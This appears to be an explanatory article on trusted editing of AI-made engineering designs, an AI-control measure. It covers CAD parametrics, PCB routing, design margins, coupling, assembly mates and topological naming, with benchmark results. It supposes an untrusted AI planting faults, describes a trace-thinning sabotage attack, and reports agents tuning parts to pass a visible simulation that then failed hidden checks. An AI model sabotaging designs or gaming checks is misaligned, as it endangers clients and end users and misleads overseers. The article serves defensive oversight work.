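# Trusted editing of tightly coupled engineering designs

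## What trusted editing of an engineering design involves

Trusted editing is one way to correct suspicious parts of a design made by a highly capable AI system that the client does not trust. Suppose a reviewer checks the AI system's complete design for a machine or an electronic device and finds a dimension that looks wrong or a copper track that takes an odd route. The reviewer cannot tell whether the AI system made a mistake, had a good reason, or planted a fault. If the same AI system corrected the item, the suspicion would remain, so the client gives the job to a trusted editor, which is a person, a software tool or a weaker AI model that the client relies on not to sabotage the design. The trusted editor is usually less skilled than the untrusted designer, since otherwise the client could have given it the whole job.

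In trusted editing, the trusted editor rewrites the suspicious part of the untrusted design and keeps the rest. Deferring to a trusted design means replacing the untrusted design, or a whole module of it, with one from a trusted source. Researchers first developed both ideas for computer code in AI control, the branch of AI safety that looks for ways to get useful work from AI systems that may be acting against their users. "Trusted" refers only to motive, so a trusted editor can still misread a drawing or choose the wrong resistor.

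### What a design file contains

An engineering "design file" is usually a set of linked files. For mechanical parts, the main one is a parametric CAD (computer-aided design) model. Its parameters are named numbers, such as the thickness of a plate. Its sketches are flat outlines whose lines obey dimensions and relations, such as two edges staying parallel. Its features are modelling steps, such as a "pad", which thickens a sketch into a solid, or a "pocket", which cuts a sketched shape out of one. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) adds the record of dependencies between these steps, the element that matters most to an editor. When someone changes an early parameter, the CAD program recomputes everything that depends on it.

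Designers can organize this information very differently. One reference model in that benchmark, a trussed plate 549 mm tall with 18 openings, has 86 key parameters in one sketch and one pad. Another, a connector with a fork at one end, spreads 44 key parameters over eight sketches, four pads and four pockets. To move one opening in the plate, an editor has to open a sketch that also fixes the outline, the mounting holes and every other opening. An AI system's output can be even harder to edit. Chen and colleagues warn that it can resemble the requested part but contain a static shape in place of the features. Such a model has no thickness parameter to correct, so the editor would have to rebuild the part before changing it.

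An assembly file positions finished parts relative to one another through mates. A mate ties a specific face or edge on one part to one on another, so that a plate sits flat on a post or a shaft turns in a hole. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), which tests AI systems on parts and assemblies, uses seven kinds of mate, from rigid ones that allow no motion to ball joints. To recover a mate, a model must identify both the kind of joint and the exact pair of faces or edges.

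*Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce, 2026) describes the electronic half of a design as starting from specifications. Engineers derive a bill of materials, which is the list of components, and draw a schematic, a diagram of which component terminals connect to which. The netlist lists the same connections, and each entry, called a net, is a group of terminals that must join electrically. The circuit has no shape until layout, which gives every component a position on the printed circuit board. Routing then joins the metal pads of each net with traces, the flat copper tracks on the board, and with vias, which carry a connection from one copper layer to another. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that a routed board must also obey design rules on trace width, vias and the clearance between copper features.

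A suspect item in such a file can be very small. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an attack that alters the cross-section of a trace so that the trace ages early and eventually breaks the circuit or damages a component with heat. The change in resistance may be too slight for an inspector to detect.

Finally, a design has stated requirements, such as what load the part must carry, how hot the device may get, and how fast the memory must run. An editor can't read these from the shapes or the netlist. To compare how two versions of a part respond to stress, Singh and colleagues first had to fix the same material, supports and loads for both. Without the requirements, an editor can see what the designer chose but has to guess why.

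### Constraints and feasible designs

A constraint is a condition that the design must satisfy. Some constraints come from the requirements, some from the manufacturer's rules, and some from plain geometry, since two solid parts cannot occupy the same space. Write the adjustable values of a design as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Each constraint then takes the form

gⱼ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ 0.

For a transistor that must stay at or below 125 °C, g is the predicted temperature minus 125, and the margin is how far g is below zero. A design is feasible when all of its constraints hold. Most constraints involve more than one value. The transistor's temperature, for example, depends on the current through it, the heat sink above it and the air around it. Engineers call this kind of dependence coupling.

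Whether a design counts as feasible depends on which constraints are checked. *PCBWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that route circuit boards, uses a geometric standard that requires every net to be connected and every trace to follow the design rules. A board can pass this demanding test and still work badly. Zhang and colleagues found fully connected boards on which their AI system had overlooked differential pairs, which are pairs of traces that jointly carry one signal and must be routed together.

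The same caution applies to judging an edit. Singh and colleagues count an edit to a CAD part as successful if the edited model still runs, makes the requested change, and preserves every property on a hidden list. This is close to what a client would want from trusted editing. But the list covers only the geometry of a single part, so an edit could pass every check and still cause a neighboring part to overheat.

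A programmer who rewrites a suspicious function can often test it through its interface, because the rest of the program depends only on the outputs it returns for given inputs. A physical part, by contrast, affects its surroundings in ways beyond its intended output. It takes up room, gives off heat, transmits load to whatever holds it, and may disturb nearby circuits with electrical noise. The question is whether a trusted editor can correct one item in such a design without spoiling the rest, and what tools or limits would make that possible.

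Finding a flaw late is also expensive. A flaw in a board usually means building the board again, according to Srinivasan and colleagues. A flaw in a chip costs much more. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of one set of masks, the stencils that print a chip's layers, at more than $30 million for an advanced manufacturing process, and a software patch cannot fix a bug found after production.

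### What AI systems can already design

AI systems now produce hardware designs good enough to make trusted editing a practical problem. Progress in CAD has been fast. Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools on a benchmark that includes rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 0.444. In May, *BenchCAD* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, found that leading models failed to carry out localized edits faithfully, but that finding may already be out of date.

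Near-perfect scores are harder to reach on other tests. In the September results of Chen and colleagues, the best of 13 systems averaged 61.03 percent across creating, editing and reconstructing parts. *CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026) gave 11 AI agents (models that work through a task with tools) mechanical jobs based on real industrial parts, and the strongest reached 75.0 percent. Agents designing load-bearing parts could run a stress simulation while they worked, and they tuned their parts to pass it. The parts then failed a separate final check, which applied loads the agents had not seen. These failures can be explained without sabotage, but a client who saw only the first simulation would have accepted a bad part.

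There is less evidence on edits, and most of it concerns weaker models. Singh and colleagues tested eight models, since surpassed by newer ones, on 300 edits to supplied CAD files. The models succeeded between 59.3 and 72.3 percent of the time. When they built the same parts from scratch, only 6.3 to 41.4 percent of the results behaved correctly as the evaluators varied a parameter. This gap is mildly encouraging for trusted editing, which depends on an editor being able to improve a design it could not have made. The models did much worse on assemblies, where the best one identified a joint and reproduced its motion in 15.8 percent of cases.

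How well a model edits a design also depends on the kind of edit. *LLM4CAD-Editor* (2026) describes a fairly small language model specially trained in CAD editing, which a client might plausibly use as a trusted editor. The study measured how much each edited shape overlapped the intended one, with 1 for a perfect match. The model averaged 0.935 when the instruction concerned a parameter, 0.871 when it concerned a modelling operation, and 0.708 when it concerned what the part was supposed to do. A reviewer's suspicion will often be of the last kind, such as "This bracket seems too weak," which doesn't give the editor a specific value to enter.

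*Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that Claude designed, none of which needed fixes to its circuitry. The models Anthropic had tried a little over a year earlier could not reliably lay out a board. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also turn a schematic into a fully routed board. In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) reports that it scored 69.3 percent, plus or minus 10, on an independent electrical engineering benchmark, and points out that a production board has to survive edge cases, review by several engineers and stringent testing that a one-off prototype can skip. Complex boards are still harder to design. The routing agent that Zhang and colleagues built produced clean boards in at least 94.9 percent of cases on three of its four test sets. On the fourth,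 which consisted of real boards, it produced clean boards in 40 percent of cases, though it completed an average of 94.9 percent of the connections.

Agents have come closest to full autonomy in chip design. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent turned a 219-word requirements document into the complete layout of a working processor in 12 hours. Its successor, which ran on models released in April 2026, spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for language models. In a task closer to editing, Krishna and colleagues also had the successor add a major function to an existing network switch, using the switch's existing data and control interfaces. It succeeded, with considerably more detailed instructions than they typically gave for a design from scratch. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has since set out 165 tasks in which agents draw chip layouts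 from lists of transistors and their connections. Only layouts that pass physical and functional checks are scored for performance and area.

Companies that sell design software promise more. Cadence has announced what it calls the first fully autonomous AI design engineer (Evertiq, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*, 2026). Siemens and Nvidia have announced agents for chips and boards that continually check their decisions against physics-based simulators (Evertiq, *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Both reports rest on press releases. The Siemens and Nvidia approach is more relevant here because a simulator that the AI system cannot alter is a natural candidate for a trusted tool.

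### The running example: a motor-drive unit

The example from here on is a motor-drive unit, which controls the current that reaches an electric motor. Its closed housing contains a circuit board mounted on standoffs, short posts that hold the board off the housing floor. A power transistor on the board gets hot as it switches the motor current on and off many times a second. A finned metal heat sink on top of the transistor carries the heat away. The board also holds a memory chip and a processor that runs the control software. The memory bus, a group of traces that carry data in parallel, connects the processor to the memory chip.

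An untrusted AI system has designed the whole unit, and a reviewer flags three suspect items. The first is the board's thickness, a single number that appears in both the mechanical model and the board file and differs from the company's usual value. The second is the transistor's switching setting, which controls how it turns on and off. The third is a trace in the memory bus whose route the design notes don't explain.

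The trusted editor could type or draw any of these corrections in a few minutes, but would need longer to find out what else in the unit depended on the old value.

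## Coupling, global constraints and margin

### When a local edit is safe

A design has some exact constraints, hₖ(x) = 0, as well as the inequalities gⱼ(x) ≤ 0, where x = (x₁, …, xₙ) contains all the adjustable values. In the motor-drive unit, for example, the board thickness in the mechanical model must equal the thickness in the board file, so h is the difference between the two.

A local edit splits x into two groups. Call the values that the editor changes u and all the others v, so that x = (u, v). The edit replaces u with u′ and leaves v alone. It is safe if

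h(u′, v) = 0 and g(u′, v) ≤ 0

for every constraint on the design. If the original design was feasible, constraints that involve only v still hold, because nothing in them has changed. The editor can check constraints that involve only u by looking at the suspect item itself. The danger lies in constraints that involve both. An edit that is safe in this sense breaks nothing, though it may still fail to remove a planted fault.

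A shared constraint can still hold after an edit because the shared quantity stays the same, as when the editor reshapes a bracket without changing its mass. Otherwise, the change has to fit within the margin. Suppose the motor-drive unit may weigh at most 900 g and the AI system's design weighs 875 g, which leaves a margin of 25 g. Mass is a global constraint, so all the parts share this margin. A correction that makes the heat sink 15 g heavier would by itself keep the unit within the limit, as would one that makes the housing 15 g heavier, but the two together put the unit 5 g over. An editor who checks each correction against the original design will miss this.

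An equality constraint has no margin. If the editor changes the board's thickness only in the mechanical model, even a tiny correction makes the two files disagree, so both copies of the thickness have to be in u.

For small changes, calculus gives a quick test. Write mⱼ = −gⱼ(x) for the margin on constraint j. The edit keeps that constraint satisfied if

Σ (∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ) Δxᵢ ≤ mⱼ,

where the sum runs over the edited values. The slopes ∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ measure how strongly each value affects the constraint. A strong effect does no harm where there is plenty of margin, and a weak one can break a constraint that has none.

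### How much room a parameter has

Engineers usually state margin on a result, such as mass, while an editor changes a parameter, such as a height. In *A Hierarchical Exploration of How Design Margins Enable Adaptability*, Jacobson and Ferguson (2023) connect the two by moving one parameter up and down, with the others fixed, and noting where each requirement fails. The parameter's "usable margin" is the range in which all requirements hold, so the tightest requirement sets it. For example, if each extra millimetre of heat-sink height adds 5 g, a mass margin of 25 g allows 5 mm of extra height, but if the lid leaves only 3 mm of free space, the usable margin is 3 mm.

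Jacobson and Ferguson apply this to a student-built rocket that comes down on two parachutes and must not drift too far. If the launch field shrinks, the rocket must drift less. A smaller first parachute would help, but its drag affects six other properties, and the change could spoil the payload's performance or prevent the rocket from being reused. A smaller main parachute would make the rocket land harder. No parameter in the recovery system affected only drift. Usable margin describes only one parameter at a time, so it can miss a combination of changes that would work.

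An editor can't safely use all of a design's margin. In *Design margins*, Eckert, Isaksson and Earl distinguish buffer, which protects against uncertainty, from excess, which is the margin left over. If variations in manufacturing can make a finished motor-drive unit up to 15 g heavier than its model, only 10 g of the 25 g margin is excess. The 15 g heat-sink correction would pass a check on the model, but some units built from the corrected design would be overweight.

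Design files often don't show what each margin is for. *Design margins in industrial practice*, by Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues, found that people who added margins often disclosed neither the amounts nor their reasons. *Margins in design*, a research review by Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), adds that suppliers may not disclose the margins in their parts, and that teams unaware of each other's allowances may add their own on top. The true margin can therefore be larger than it looks. An untrusted designer's statement of how much margin it left is no more reliable than the rest of its design, so the trusted editor has to work out the margin again.

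### Suh's design matrix

Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, describes coupling by comparing what a design must achieve with what the designer can set. He calls these functional requirements (FRs) and design parameters (DPs). With two of each,

FR₁ = A₁₁DP₁ + A₁₂DP₂
FR₂ = A₂₁DP₁ + A₂₂DP₂.

The four A values form the design matrix. Each entry measures how strongly one parameter affects one requirement. If the relationship is curved, the entry is the slope at the current setting and holds only for small changes.

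As an example, a shower delivers 6 litres a minute at 35 °C, and someone wants 7.5 litres a minute at the same temperature. The table shows three shower designs. The top row of each matrix is for flow and the bottom row for temperature.

| Kind of design | Parameters | Design matrix | How to reach the new flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled (diagonal) | Height and angle of an ideal single-lever tap, in notches | [1.5, 0]<br>[0, 5] | Raise the lever one notch |
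| Decoupled (triangular) | Valve opening in litres a minute; power in kW of a heater fed with water at 10 °C | [1, 0]<br>[−4.2, 2.4] | Open the valve, which cools the water to 30 °C, then raise the power by a quarter |
| Coupled (full) | Flow in litres a minute through a hot valve (60 °C) and a cold valve (10 °C) | [1, 1]<br>[4.2, −4.2] | Open both valves by 0.75 litres a minute |

With the heater, the order of adjustments matters. Setting the valve first and then the heater works because the heater's power does not affect flow. An editor can therefore correct the heater without changing the flow, but must retune the heater after correcting the valve.

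With two valves, correcting one requirement at a time can lead back to the starting settings. Suppose someone uses the hot valve to correct the flow and the cold valve to correct the temperature. Both valves start at 3 litres a minute. Opening the hot valve to 4.5 gives the required 7.5 litres a minute, but at 40 °C. Opening the cold valve to 4.5 restores 35 °C, but raises the flow to 9. Turning the hot valve down to 3 corrects the flow, but cools the water to 30 °C. Turning the cold valve down to 3 restores 35 °C, but returns the flow to 6. If only the hot valve were suspect, no local edit could meet the new requirement.

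Suh's "independence axiom" accepts only diagonal and triangular designs. His historical example is the Newcomen steam engine, which heated and cooled the same cylinder in every cycle, so the steam and the cooling water interfered with each other. James Watt removed the coupling by condensing the steam in a separate vessel.

A local edit can be unsafe even when the matrix is diagonal. Suh treats limits such as cost separately, as constraints, which he does not require to be independent. He notes that every design change affects cost. Two parts with unrelated functions can therefore compete for the same budget, just as the heat sink and the housing compete for the same mass allowance.

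### Telling coupling apart from size and complexity

A design can have many requirements and few parts without being coupled. Suh's example is a drinks can, which according to an industry expert meets 12 requirements with three pieces of aluminium. The requirements can stay independent because different features of one piece, such as its wall thickness and the curve of its base, serve different purposes.

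*The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design* (Frey and Hirschi, 2002) measured the effect of coupling separately from the effect of size. Twelve people moved sliders on a screen until gauges reached their target ranges. In some tasks each slider moved one gauge, and in others the sliders affected several gauges at once. The participants saw the result only when they pressed a button, much as an engineer learns the effect of a change only after running a test. They could not use pen and paper.

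With two sliders and two gauges, coupling raised the average task time from 24 to 40 seconds. The time for uncoupled tasks grew linearly with the number of variables, while each added variable multiplied the time for a coupled task by about 3.4. At that rate, a coupled task with five variables takes about 39 times as long as one with two. In pilot tests with six, many participants gave up.

A computer that has the matrix can solve the same tasks in a number of steps roughly proportional to the cube of the number of variables, which is trivial at this size. Frey and Hirschi therefore attribute the case against coupling more to human mental limits than to a law of design. Their participants had no engineering knowledge to use, so the factor of 3.4 is a poor guide to real projects. But the comparison between people and computers suggests that a trusted editor with the equations and a solver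 would handle coupling far better than one working by trial and error.

How the connections are arranged also matters. *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005; this is Eun Suk Suh, not the author of the design matrix) compares two ways of joining seven components with six links, one with a central component connected to all the others and one with the components in a chain. On the paper's modularity index, where values nearer 1 mean a more modular design, the first layout scores 0.65 and the chain 0.82. Which component is suspect matters a great deal to an editor, because a change to the central component can directly affect six others, while a change anywhere in the chain can directly affect at most two.

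Missing documentation is a separate problem. Two traces that disturb each other electrically are coupled whether or not anyone has documented it. A CAD model records dependencies between shapes, so thickening a plate won't normally update the predicted temperature of a nearby transistor. Much of the coupling that design files leave out comes from physical side effects like this.

### Why power makes a design harder to divide

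Some products have many more of these side effects than others. Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, attributes the difference to power. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had urged his group to design complex machines the way engineers design digital chips, and he set out to explain why this was not possible.

In a digital chip, the signals carry so little power that only their logical meaning matters. The circuits can tolerate a good deal of error. In Whitney's example, a chip reads anything between 0 and 0.5 volts as a 0. In a machine that handles kilowatts or more, side effects such as vibration and heat can be as powerful as the main function, and designers can't simply block them. A jet engine's rotor has to be balanced to within 0.01 percent or it will explode.

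Power also makes parts behave differently once they are connected. A logic gate passes a signal forward and draws almost no power from the gate before it, so it works much the same alone or among millions of others. A propeller loads the turbine that drives it. Whitney estimates that isolating the two as well as logic gates would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan. Engineers test car transmissions with a load attached for the same reason.

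Mechanical parts also tend to do several jobs. The outer case of an automatic transmission carries loads, holds fluid in, reduces noise and keeps the gears and shafts in position. A separate part for each job would make the transmission too big, heavy or wasteful of energy.

For these reasons, Whitney argues, engineers cannot separate the design of mechanical parts from the design of the whole system. Chip designers can, because they build from a library of small circuits, called cells, that others have already verified, and they can often prove that the combined logic is correct. Mechanical designers can choose some motors, valves and fasteners from a catalogue, but most of the parts that perform a product's main functions are new or adapted for it. Whitney concludes that engineers must therefore verify later changes on the whole system.

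Modern chips seem to undermine this contrast, since heat limits their speed and closely packed wires disturb one another. Whitney conceded part of this in a footnote, where he wrote that dense packing and clusters of hot components can make system-level checks necessary in chips too. In his lecture slides, *Constraints*, Whitney (2011) goes further and counts hot processors as evidence for his argument, because as chips came to handle more power, their designers had to work more closely with the people who designed the cooling, the software and the rest of the computer. Weinstein (2004), in *Power Management as a System-Level Inhibitor of Modularity*, a thesis that Whitney supervised, makes the same case for laptops, where heat and battery life favored more integrated designs.

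This answer works well for heat but less well for electrical noise, which can cause trouble at very low power. Whitney's remedy for interference between wires was to move them farther apart, which requires room, so crowding can couple parts that carry hardly any power. A chip's logic is easier to isolate than its physical layout, but replacing some gates with others that compute the same function can still make a signal arrive late. In the motor-drive unit, the transistor setting needs a system-level check because of the power involved, and the memory trace needs one because of its close neighbors.

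### Why good designs leave little margin

Crowded, tightly coupled designs are often good ones. When a product has to be light, small and efficient, it helps to make parts share functions and to remove spare material. Hölttä and colleagues looked for this effect by taking apart two pairs of products from 1996 to 2000. The products in each pair did much the same job, but one had to be portable.

| Product | Functions per component | Modularity index | Density of links between modules |
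|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 4.07 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Cell phone | 4.64 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Desktop computer | 4.43 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Laptop | 6.00 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The portable product was less modular on every measure. However, two pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the phones barely differed (0.59 and 0.57) on another index that combines links within and between modules. Hölttä and colleagues also cite a Boeing concept for an airliner whose wings and body merge into one shape. Boeing projected that it would burn 32 percent less fuel per seat than a conventional airliner of similar capacity. But the same body provides lift, holds the passengers and helps control the aircraft, so changing its shape can affect all three.

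Spacecraft involve a similar trade-off. Jones (2017), in *Axiomatic Design of Space Life Support Systems*, explains that short missions can carry all their air and water, while longer ones save supplies by recycling them. More recycling couples the life-support systems more tightly. Jones also observes that engineers and operators think well of many mature, strongly coupled designs, which is hard to reconcile with Suh's axiom.

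Optimization reduces margins. Suppose a designer wants the lightest possible plate that bends no more than 0.50 mm under load. While the plate bends less than that, the designer can make it thinner to save weight. The designer stops only when the plate reaches this limit or another one, so at the optimum at least one constraint has no margin left. Suppose the plate reaches the bending limit at a thickness of 4 mm. The bending of a flat plate varies with the inverse cube of its thickness, so an editor who "corrects" the thickness to a standard 3.8 mm, a 5 percent reduction, increases the bending to 0.50 × (4/3.8)³ ≈ 0.58 mm, about 17 percent over the limit.

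Brahma and Wynn, in *Calculating Target Thresholds for the Margin Value Method Using Computational Tools*, explain that excess margin helps a design absorb changes but makes it heavier and more expensive. To find excess in a flange coupling, a part that joins two shafts, they use topology optimization, in which software works out where material can be removed without weakening the part too much. The excess they find is an opportunity to improve the design, but a later editor would also need it to absorb changes.

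An untrusted AI system that optimizes hard is therefore likely to leave its editor less margin than a human team would. Human designers sometimes stop optimizing because further work would cost more than it saved, and Brahma and colleagues list this as one source of unplanned margin. An AI system that can easily run thousands of extra calculations has less reason to stop. In Wu's tests, the load-bearing parts that failed the final check behaved as parts with little margin would. An honest optimizer also produces thin margins, so they are not a sign of sabotage.

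Some margin usually remains in a design. Brahma and colleagues note that standard parts, and parts shared across a range of products, are often stronger or more capable than any one product needs. The processor and memory chip in the motor-drive unit may well be such parts. A client can also require a margin of at least m on a constraint in advance by replacing g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) ≤ −m. The product may then be heavier, larger or more expensive, and the client has to choose m before knowing which part a reviewer will flag.

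## Assembly mates and tolerance chains

The suspect board in the motor-drive unit is 1.6 mm thick, but the company normally uses 2.0 mm. If a trusted editor changes the thickness to 2.0 mm, the effect on the rest of the CAD model depends on how the untrusted designer linked the parts. Whether the finished units still fit also depends on manufacturing variation, which an ordinary CAD model leaves out.

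### How mates hold parts in place

A degree of freedom is an independent way of moving. A loose rigid part has six, since it can slide along three axes and turn about each of them. Mates remove degrees of freedom. A mate that keeps the board flat on its standoffs removes three, because the board can no longer rise or tilt. It can still slide in two directions and spin. A pin through a close-fitting hole stops the sliding, and a second pin through another hole stops the spinning.

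These mates impose seven conditions on a board with six degrees of freedom: three from the flat contact and two from each pin. The extra condition is redundant as long as the holes are exactly as far apart as the pins. If an editor moves one hole 0.2 mm farther from the other, no position of the board satisfies every mate. Deleting a mate to clear the error may leave the board free to move.

The file may not state what motion the designer intended. *Automatic assembly modeling through attention-based assembly feature mate prediction* (2026) explains that mainstream CAD programs store each mate as a local relation, such as two aligned axes. The permitted motion depends on all the mates together and may not be recorded anywhere. An editor who replaces one mate can therefore lock a hinge without seeing any mention of a hinge. Checking the parts one by one won't reveal the problem because, as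 *ASSEMCAD* (2026) points out, an assembly's function also depends on its mates and contacts.

### Sketch constraints as equations

Sketches work in a similar way, with points and lines in place of solid parts. Fudos, Hoffmann and Joan-Arinyo (2018), in *Tree-decomposable and Underconstrained Geometric Constraint Problems*, treat a sketch as a system of equations. A point in a plane has two degrees of freedom, its coordinates x and y. A required distance d between points A and B adds one equation,

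(x_A − x_B)² + (y_A − y_B)² = d²,

and making the two points coincide adds two. A rigid flat shape that may lie anywhere in the plane keeps three degrees of freedom, two for its position and one for its direction. Four points have eight coordinates, so it takes five independent distances to fix their shape.

A sketch is under-constrained if it has too few constraints to stop every part from moving, and over-constrained if it has more constraints than degrees of freedom. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) notes that an over-constrained sketch may still have a solution if its constraints are consistent, as with the two pins before the edit.

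Counting equations doesn't always reveal the problem. Six points need nine distances to fix their shape, but Fudos and colleagues give an example with nine distances where six of them join every pair among four of the points. Those four points have one distance too many, while the other two points have one too few and can still move. Another of their examples is a triangle with three prescribed angles. If the angles add up to 180 degrees, the triangle can be any size, and if they don't, it can't exist. When the angles do add up, an editor who changes one from 60 to 65 degrees and leaves the others alone makes the sketch impossible.

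### When the solver finds the wrong shape

An edit can also satisfy every equation and still give the wrong shape. Suppose the centre of a hole must lie 50 mm from each of two corners that are 60 mm apart. It can be 40 mm above or below the line between the corners. Fudos and colleagues call choosing the intended solution the "root identification problem". They note that the number of solutions can grow exponentially with the number of objects, so a program can't reasonably list them all and let the user pick.

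The positions in the drawing help determine which solution the program finds. *Computer-Aided Design as Language* (2021) explains that the solver treats the coordinates it receives as an initial guess and adjusts them until all the constraints hold. A small edit usually leads to a nearby solution of the same kind, but a large one may lead to the mirror image. The mirror image also satisfies every constraint, so the program has no violation to report.

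Some edits have no solution. If the corners in the example are s mm apart, the hole's height above them is √(50² − (s/2)²). At 96 mm the height is 14 mm, and at 98 mm it is about 10 mm, so a 2 mm edit moves the hole by 4 mm. Beyond 100 mm, no point is 50 mm from both corners, so the hole cannot be placed. The slope test for small changes becomes unreliable near such a limit because the slope changes quickly there.

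Adding constraints to an under-constrained sketch can make it safer to edit, but it can also damage the sketch. In one example from *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, an extra constraint that makes two points coincide flattens the sketch.

Some CAD programs let an editor bypass the parameters and push or pull a face directly. *Variational Direct Modeling* (2023) describes two ways this can go wrong. The moved face may become parallel to a face it used to meet, which removes their shared edge and leaves an opening in the solid. Even if the program repairs the shape, the stored constraints may still describe the old shape, so the part looks correct until the next edit makes the program apply those constraints.

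### When a feature loses its face or edge

Later features in a CAD model refer to geometry that earlier ones created. A fillet, for example, rounds off a specific edge. If an edit removes that edge, the fillet fails. In a more awkward case, the edge survives but the program can no longer identify it as the one to round off.

In *Generic Naming in Generative, Constraint-Based Design*, Capoyleas, Chen and Hoffmann (1994) produced this error in three modelling steps in the CAD program Pro/ENGINEER. They made a block, cut a round slot across it, and rounded one of the edges where the slot met the top of the block. When they shifted the slot, the rounding moved to a different edge. The same two surfaces met at both edges, so naming those surfaces was not enough to identify either edge. They propose also recording the neighbouring faces and edges and the directions in which the faces run. Neighbours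 alone are not always enough, because two edges of a symmetrical part may have identical surroundings.

Capoyleas and colleagues write that tolerances and stress simulation settings also depend on such names. A broken reference could therefore put the correct tolerance on the wrong face or apply a simulated load in the wrong place.

*Topological naming problem*, a page in the documentation of the free CAD program FreeCAD, gives a simple example of how the damage spreads. A user stacks three pads, each drawn on the top face of the one below. The third pad's sketch refers to "Face13", the top of the second pad. The user then extends the second pad past the edge of the first. The second pad rebuilds correctly, but its top is now Face14, and Face13 is on its side. The third sketch therefore moves to the side, and its pad is detached from the rest of the part. An editor who inspected only the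 pad they had changed would find nothing wrong.

Since version 1.0, FreeCAD normally marks the feature whose reference broke. Sometimes it suggests a replacement, but it repairs the reference automatically only when it has enough information to make the right replacement fairly certain, because a wrong repair would hide the fault again. Automatic repair is less likely to work when the editor adds or deletes a step in the middle of the history. The documentation advises users to attach sketches to fixed reference planes instead of faces. This takes more work and makes the model more stable, but the sketch doesn't follow a face that moves. An editor who thickens the plate below the sketch may have to move the plane as well.

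A trusted editor who uses a different CAD program from the untrusted designer has another reason to be careful. SOLIDWORKS's *Face and Edge Identifiers During Import* explains that the program uses identifiers from the original file to match features to imported geometry, and to rebuild those features when the user imports a newer version of the file. The page warns that these identifiers are "not guaranteed to be persistent forever".

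A reference can also be wrong from the start without affecting the first shape. Cheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling*, compare two versions of a pipe that look identical. Only the first has a path that refers to an edge of the part, so only the first follows when someone changes the part's width. Their system numbers the edges and faces so that an AI model can refer to them explicitly. To test editability, the researchers increased every extrusion depth by 10 percent. Their system improved the average overlap with the correct shapes by 7.0 percent on one test set and 4.2 percent on another.

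A trusted editor could use that test before correcting a suspect dimension. The editor can change related dimensions slightly, rebuild the model and see what doesn't update with them. This may reveal a missing dependency, whether the untrusted designer left it out by accident or on purpose, but it won't reveal one that matters only for larger changes.

### What HistCAD found about edits

*HistCAD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's constraints matter when someone edits it. Its dataset contains 180,495 construction histories, which record the steps that built each part, and about 3.5 million sketch constraints. Of these histories, 162,143 are in the Academic collection, and most are only one or two steps long. The other 18,352, in the Industrial collection, average 6.23 steps and include fillets and other operations that the Academic histories lack.

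The researchers chose 500 histories from each collection and prepared one edit for each. The edit changed a length, distance, radius or diameter in one sketch, making it 10 to 30 percent smaller or 11 to 43 percent larger. To succeed, a model had to pass four checks:

1. Before the edit, it reproduced the original geometry.
2. After the edit, the chosen quantity had the requested value.
3. The edited sketch kept every relation and unedited dimension on a list drawn from the original constraints. Most lengths had to match within 0.01 mm, and right angles within half a degree.
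4. The whole part rebuilt without an error.

In a controlled comparison, Dong and colleagues made two versions of each model. One kept all its constraints. In the other, the edited sketch kept only the constraints that joined the endpoints of its lines and curves, and the remaining sketches were unchanged.

| Collection | Constraints in the edited sketch | Reached the target and rebuilt | Share of those that kept all relations | Overall success |
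|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | All | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Academic | Endpoints only | 100.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Industrial | All | 79.2% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Industrial | Endpoints only | 82.4% | 44.4% | 36.6% |

The stripped models reached the target and rebuilt slightly more often than the complete ones, as one would expect, since a sketch with fewer constraints has fewer ways to contradict an edit. But an editor who checked only that the number had changed and the part had rebuilt would accept many spoiled designs. Even without their constraints, 81.8 percent of relations and dimensions other than coinciding points survived in the Academic set, and 73.0 percent in the Industrial set. However, each edit had about ten relations or dimensions to preserve, and it failed if even one was lost.

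These figures depend on how the researchers selected the edits. They kept only edits that worked in the target sketch when all of its constraints were present, which is why the complete models score 100 percent for keeping relations. They also required each edit to have at least one relation to preserve besides joined endpoints. The comparison is therefore good evidence that missing constraints can ruin an edit that would otherwise work, but it doesn't measure how often edits to ordinary models fail.

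The selection did not include building the solid from the edited sketch, so failures at that stage or later stayed in the results. Even with every constraint in place, 20.8 percent of the industrial edits failed, compared with 0.4 percent of the academic ones. About 70 percent of the industrial histories had further steps after the edited sketch, compared with 32 percent of the academic ones. Most histories in the Academic collection also come from the DeepCAD dataset. *AI+CAD Data Representation Architecture* (2026) criticizes DeepCAD for recording no dependencies between its modelling steps, so an edit to one step can break less in the next.

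The 20.8 percent may be too high for models in their original CAD software. HistCAD finds the edge for a fillet by searching near a stored point, and that point doesn't move when the edit moves the edge. A program with better naming might have kept some of these parts from failing.

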